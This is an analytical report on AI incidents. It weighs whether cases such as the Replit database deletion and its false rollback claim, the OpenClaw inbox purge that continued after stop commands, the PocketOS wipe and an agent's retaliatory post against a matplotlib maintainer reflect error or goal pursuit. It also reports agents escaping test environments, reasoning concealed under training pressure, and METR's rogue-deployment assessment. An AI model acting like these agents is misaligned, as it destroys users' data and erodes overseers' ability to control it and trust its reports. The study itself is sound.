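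Systematic faults require a change to the system. In Tempe, rerunning Uber's software on the same sensor data would probably have produced a wrong prediction every time. Uber had to make the software keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. Aesthetify added a filter that stopped its chatbot from using the German word for "specialist", whichever title the model would otherwise have produced.

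Developers can often tell which remedy they need by rerunning the failed task at least 30 times under the same conditions. If the system fails every time, they should look for a fault in its design or training. If it fails only occasionally, using the most common of several answers or adding a check may be enough. Outsiders can rarely run this test, because public incident reports seldom include the exact inputs or software version.

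## Goal-directed incidents, and what their rarity shows

In some incidents, a software agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for, sometimes against a direct instruction. These fit neither misuse nor simple error, and outsiders can't tell whether the agent misunderstood its task or was pursuing an aim its user did not want. The record contains few of them, and researchers disagree about what their rarity implies for future systems.

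### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent reportedly deleted the live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*). By Lemkin's account, it then told him that it had panicked after seeing empty query results, and that rolling the database back to an earlier state would not recover the data. He tried the rollback anyway, and it restored the data.

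Error explains the deletion better than the pursuit of a goal does. Changing databases was part of the agent's ordinary work, and a model can lose track of an instruction during a long session or take an empty result as a sign that something needs rebuilding. The deletion also served no obvious goal. An agent trying to finish the app above all else would have had good reason to keep the app's data.

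The false statement about the rollback is more worrying, because it could have stopped Lemkin from undoing the damage. But models often make false claims about how software works, and the agent had already admitted the deletion, which suggests it was not trying to conceal it. The agent's claim that it panicked is poor evidence of why it acted as it did, because the model produced that explanation afterwards, much as ChatGPT assured Schwartz that *Varghese* was a real case.

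The session's logs could settle much of this. They would show whether the freeze instruction was still in the text the model was processing when it issued the command, whether its written reasoning mentioned the freeze, and whether the agent had checked the rollback feature. If it had found that the feature worked and then said it didn't, the statement was a deception rather than a guess.

Replit could also have restored the session to the moment before the deletion and run it 30 times with that command blocked. An agent that had made a mistake would often stop or ask for help, while one set on making the change would keep looking for another way.

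Kumar and colleagues class the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a task Lemkin had given it. Replit's chief executive responded by promising to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which would protect users whichever explanation is right.

### The OpenClaw agent and the inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source framework that lets a language model act on a user's files and accounts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. By her account, she told it to suggest messages to delete or archive and to wait for her approval, but it started clearing the inbox without waiting.

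Reports differ on how far the agent got. Atherton, in the title of an AI Incident Database entry, writes that it "tried to delete" its user's emails. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes it as deleting or archiving hundreds of them. In both accounts it carried on after she told it to stop, and *Scheming in the wild* adds that it later acknowledged breaking her instructions.

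According to Yue, the incident began because her real inbox was much larger than the one she had practiced on. The agent had to condense its record of the conversation to make room, and in doing so it lost the instruction to wait. If she is right, the agent was following her request without its most important condition.

That doesn't explain why it continued after the stop commands. The software may have been working through a batch of deletions and passed her messages to the model only when the batch ended, which would be a design fault. Or the model may have read "stop" and then ordered more deletions. Timestamps for each message and deletion would show which happened.

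The second possibility would be closer to a goal-directed failure, since the agent would have kept pursuing an aim that its user plainly no longer wanted, though the aim would still have come from her original request. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that training may similarly give coding assistants an implicit goal of writing and releasing code, which they then pursue even when a user forbids it. Testers could check this by telling an agent to stop at different points in a task and seeing whether it ignores the command more often when it has nearly finished.

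### Other deletions, and an agent that retaliated

Several agents have since destroyed data in similar ways. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor deleted the database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task and reports a 30-hour outage. Google's Antigravity wiped a user's entire drive when asked to clear a project's cache. According to Atherton, another agent allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos while organizing a desktop.

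All of these look like mistakes by software that had more access than it needed. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access as a cause of agent incidents, separate from any flaw in the model.

An incident in February 2026 is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such a post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues interpret the post as a manipulative attempt to get the code accepted.

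The agent was clearly responding to Shambaugh's refusal, and it took several steps to do so. But language models are trained on many angry posts by rejected contributors, so it may have been imitating those posts without any plan to change his mind. Its later actions could help distinguish imitation from a plan. An agent with the goal of getting its code accepted should have followed up with Shambaugh or approached other maintainers, whereas an imitator might have stopped once the post was up. Ars Technica retracted an article about the incident that presented apparently AI-generated text as quotations from Shambaugh.

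An agent's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to its motive. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behavior. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that a line such as "I should conceal this from the user" may not reflect what produced the model's answer. Investigators therefore also need records of what the agent did, how its developer trained and configured it, and what tools it could use.

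### Counts of agent failures

The *Agent Incident Registry* holds 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Most involve security: 199 are vulnerabilities that researchers or vendors disclosed, 110 are attacks or attempted attacks, and 86 are research demonstrations. The other 92 are safety failures, meaning no attacker triggered them, and 87 of these caused real harm.

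Only some of the 92 resemble the Replit case. The registry's tables imply that 44 involved machines such as self-driving vehicles and robots, and that in ten more the AI system did not take the harmful action. In the remaining 38, a generative system acted, and 34 of those caused real harm. The label means only that there was no attacker, so the 38 could include both errors and cases where the system pursued a goal.

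Kumar and colleagues warn that none of these figures is a failure rate. Real harm occurred in 95 percent of the recorded safety failures, mainly because harmless ones rarely become public. Among generative systems that acted, the share of records with real harm is 8 percent for simple assistants and 54 percent for fully autonomous agents. This gap is weak evidence against autonomy because the two groups contain different kinds of records. Vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which seldom harm anyone, make up 76 of the 83 records for assistants but only 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents.

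The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, so the review doesn't show how often two people would independently agree.

The largest count of reported deception and disobedience comes from posts on X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 incidents between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. They collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. One language model filtered out the clearly irrelevant posts, and another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. The researchers kept the 895 that scored at least 5 and merged duplicates. The Loss of Control Observatory, which continues this count, had recorded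 more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by late August, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

This count of goal-directed failures is unreliable. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, which means the evidence was partial, the behavior was minor or there were doubts about the source. Only the matplotlib case scored 8, and none scored 9. Screenshots can be fake, and X overrepresents people who work with technology. The researchers compared the model's scores with human ones on only 52 posts. They also don't know how many conversations took place, so they can't say whether agents became less obedient or more people started using them.

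The scoring model was instructed to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, but the 698 incidents probably still include some ordinary errors. One of the 698 is the OpenClaw incident, at least part of which has an ordinary explanation. Another involves an AI system that reported results for a trading strategy it had never tested, which could equally be a hallucination. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that limited ability may explain the most damaging cases, including the deleted databases, better than scheming does.

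*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a stricter test. It lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR chose the 18 as the most interesting of a larger number, and took every incident from public documents that was described in enough detail. Neither group is a representative sample, so the list can't be used to estimate a rate either.

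In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that some of their agents had left test environments and reached other systems without authorization, as IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) recounts.

### The case for giving such failures less weight

Because few goal-directed incidents have been recorded, some people conclude that such failures deserve less attention than mistakes. They assume that failures rarely recorded are also rare in use, that they will stay rare, and that more frequent failures deserve more attention.

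This view is worth taking seriously because much of the other evidence comes from experiments. Anthropic has described simulations in which AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabeled transcripts, but says these were not real-world incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues summarize the criticism that such experiments are often too simple to represent real use, or in effect invite the model to misbehave. Incidents from ordinary use avoid both problems.

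Mistakes are also doing harm now. Courts keep finding invented citations, and AI scribes record wrong doses. Work on these errors is fairly certain to help, whereas work on wrong goals could address a problem that never arises.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known version of the wider argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because it is uncertain whether the danger exists. They expect organizations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so dangerous faults should show up while the stakes are low. Shah and colleagues, who leave mistakes out of their safety plan, take nearly the opposite view.

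### Whether rare in the record means rare in use

MIT labels very few incidents in the AI Incident Database as involving an AI system pursuing its own goals. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database included only a small fraction of the incidents they collected from X.

Developers have missed incidents too. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, report that after OpenAI's disclosure in the summer of 2026, similar incidents, previously undiscovered or undisclosed, came to light at other companies. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may turn out to be minor or unrelated to an agent's goals, but few can have been in any public database.

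Of the 44 incidents on METR's list, 25 involved some deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. This supports the idea that today's agents are poor at concealment, but less than it appears to, because an agent that hid its behavior successfully would not be on the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

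The press may also overreport apparent disobedience relative to other agent failures. An agent that defies its owner makes a better story than a wrong dose in a clinical note, and the OpenClaw case was even more appealing because the owner worked on AI alignment. The true frequency of apparent disobedience is unknown and could be higher or lower than the reported frequency.

### Whether they will stay rare

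Most of the incidents on record involve systems that could not have pursued a goal for long. Facial recognition software compares images and returns a match, and a support chatbot in 2022 answered a question and waited for the next one. Neither could have carried out a plan with many steps, so we can learn almost nothing about their successors from the absence of such plans in their records.

Agents that can act for hours have been in wide use only since about 2025. According to Matias and Zhang, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and half of the agents people downloaded were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

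The AI Incident Database does not yet show a clear rise. Atherton classified seven of the 109 incidents added between February and April 2026 as agent and workflow failures and another five as cybersecurity incidents, or 11 percent in total. The next roundup combined the two themes, which covered 11 of 148 incidents, or 7 percent. But both totals include attacks by people, and Atherton notes that several important agent incidents from late July missed the cutoff.

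METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents more capable than those available to the public, using access that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR to their best internal models. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

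METR's judgment about what agents could do is better evidence about the near future than a list of past accidents, though it is not a record of what agents did. The companies could also withdraw at any time without public notice and redact information. METR admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

More capable agents will not necessarily have more wrong goals. Better models may understand instructions more accurately, which would prevent cases like the PocketOS deletion. The "hot mess" experiments also found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how systematic its errors are. Narayanan and Kapoor expect deployment to be gradual, which helps if agents behave the same way in small jobs as in large ones. But Yue's agent did well on her practice inbox and failed on the real one, apparently just because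 the real one was bigger.

### Frequency and severity

Goal-directed failures could deserve as much attention as mistakes, even if they stay rare, if they did enough damage. Suppose 10,000 mistakes a year cost $10,000 each, for a total of $100 million. A goal-directed failure costing $100 billion would have the same expected yearly cost if its chance of happening in a given year were one in 1,000. If the chance were one in 100,000, the expected yearly cost would be $1 million.

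The same arithmetic can justify almost any conclusion, because someone can always imagine a worse disaster. It is useful only with some evidence of how likely the disaster is, and past counts can't provide that for a type of event that has never happened. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe most of the harm so far as minor or easy to reverse, since agents mainly work with code and data that have backups. They expect the same behavior to do much more damage if companies give agents control of financial systems or infrastructure.

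### How much an expected absence shows

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far the record should change someone's mind. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that capable agents will often pursue harmful goals unless developers find better safeguards (the "serious" view), and an 80 percent chance that their failures will remain mostly errors (the "mild" view).

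The person then learns that the record contains few goal-directed incidents. On the mild view, this was 98 percent likely. On the serious view it was still 90 percent likely, because most of the systems in the record could not have pursued goals for long and few outsiders could have seen it if they had. The probability of the serious view becomes

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 0.187

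Belief in it falls from 20 percent to about 19. The record barely matters because both views predicted it. Other observations, or another estimate of what the serious view predicts, would have a larger effect:

| Observation | Likelihood on the serious view | Likelihood on the mild view | Belief in the serious view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few incidents, from systems mostly unable to pursue goals | 90% | 98% | 19% |
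| Few incidents, from systems that would often have shown the problem | 50% | 98% | 11% |
| A thorough audit of capable agents finds no clear case | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| The same audit finds a clear case | 80% | 5% | 80% |

The first two rows show that much of the disagreement is about whether the agents of 2025 and 2026 were already capable enough to reveal the problem. Someone who thinks they were should find the rarity of goal-directed incidents moderately reassuring. For someone who thinks the relevant abilities are only now arriving, that rarity is slight evidence for the mild view and no reason to worry more.

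If goal-directed incidents remain rare, their rarity should become stronger evidence each year, because agents are becoming more capable and more people are using them. But this depends on outsiders being able to see the failures. If companies keep most incidents private, another year with few public reports will be nearly as likely whichever view is correct.

### Observations that would change the estimate

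The most useful evidence would come from searching real transcripts. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes examining the worst examples first and then measuring the base rate of scheming. If even the worst examples look harmless, researchers could stop and repeat the search a few months later.

Sample size would matter a great deal. If reviewers checked a million randomly chosen agent runs and found no goal-directed failures, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about three per million. If they could recognize only half of such failures, the limit would be about six per million. A clean result would therefore rule out common misbehavior but not rare disasters, since a company whose agents completed a billion runs a year could still have up to 6,000 failures at that rate.

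A single well-documented case of goal-directed failure could shift belief sharply in the other direction. The logs would have to show that the agent understood an instruction and worked around several obstacles to defeat it, while misleading the people in charge. Investigators would also need to rerun the task to see whether the agent kept reaching the same end by different routes. No public account of the Replit or OpenClaw incident includes such evidence.

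Someone outside the company would need access to collect this information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions the incident occurred and which safeguards were active. The Loss of Control Observatory has asked AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. Self-reporting would add incidents to the record faster, but if a company reported none, readers couldn't tell whether it had looked carefully or at all.
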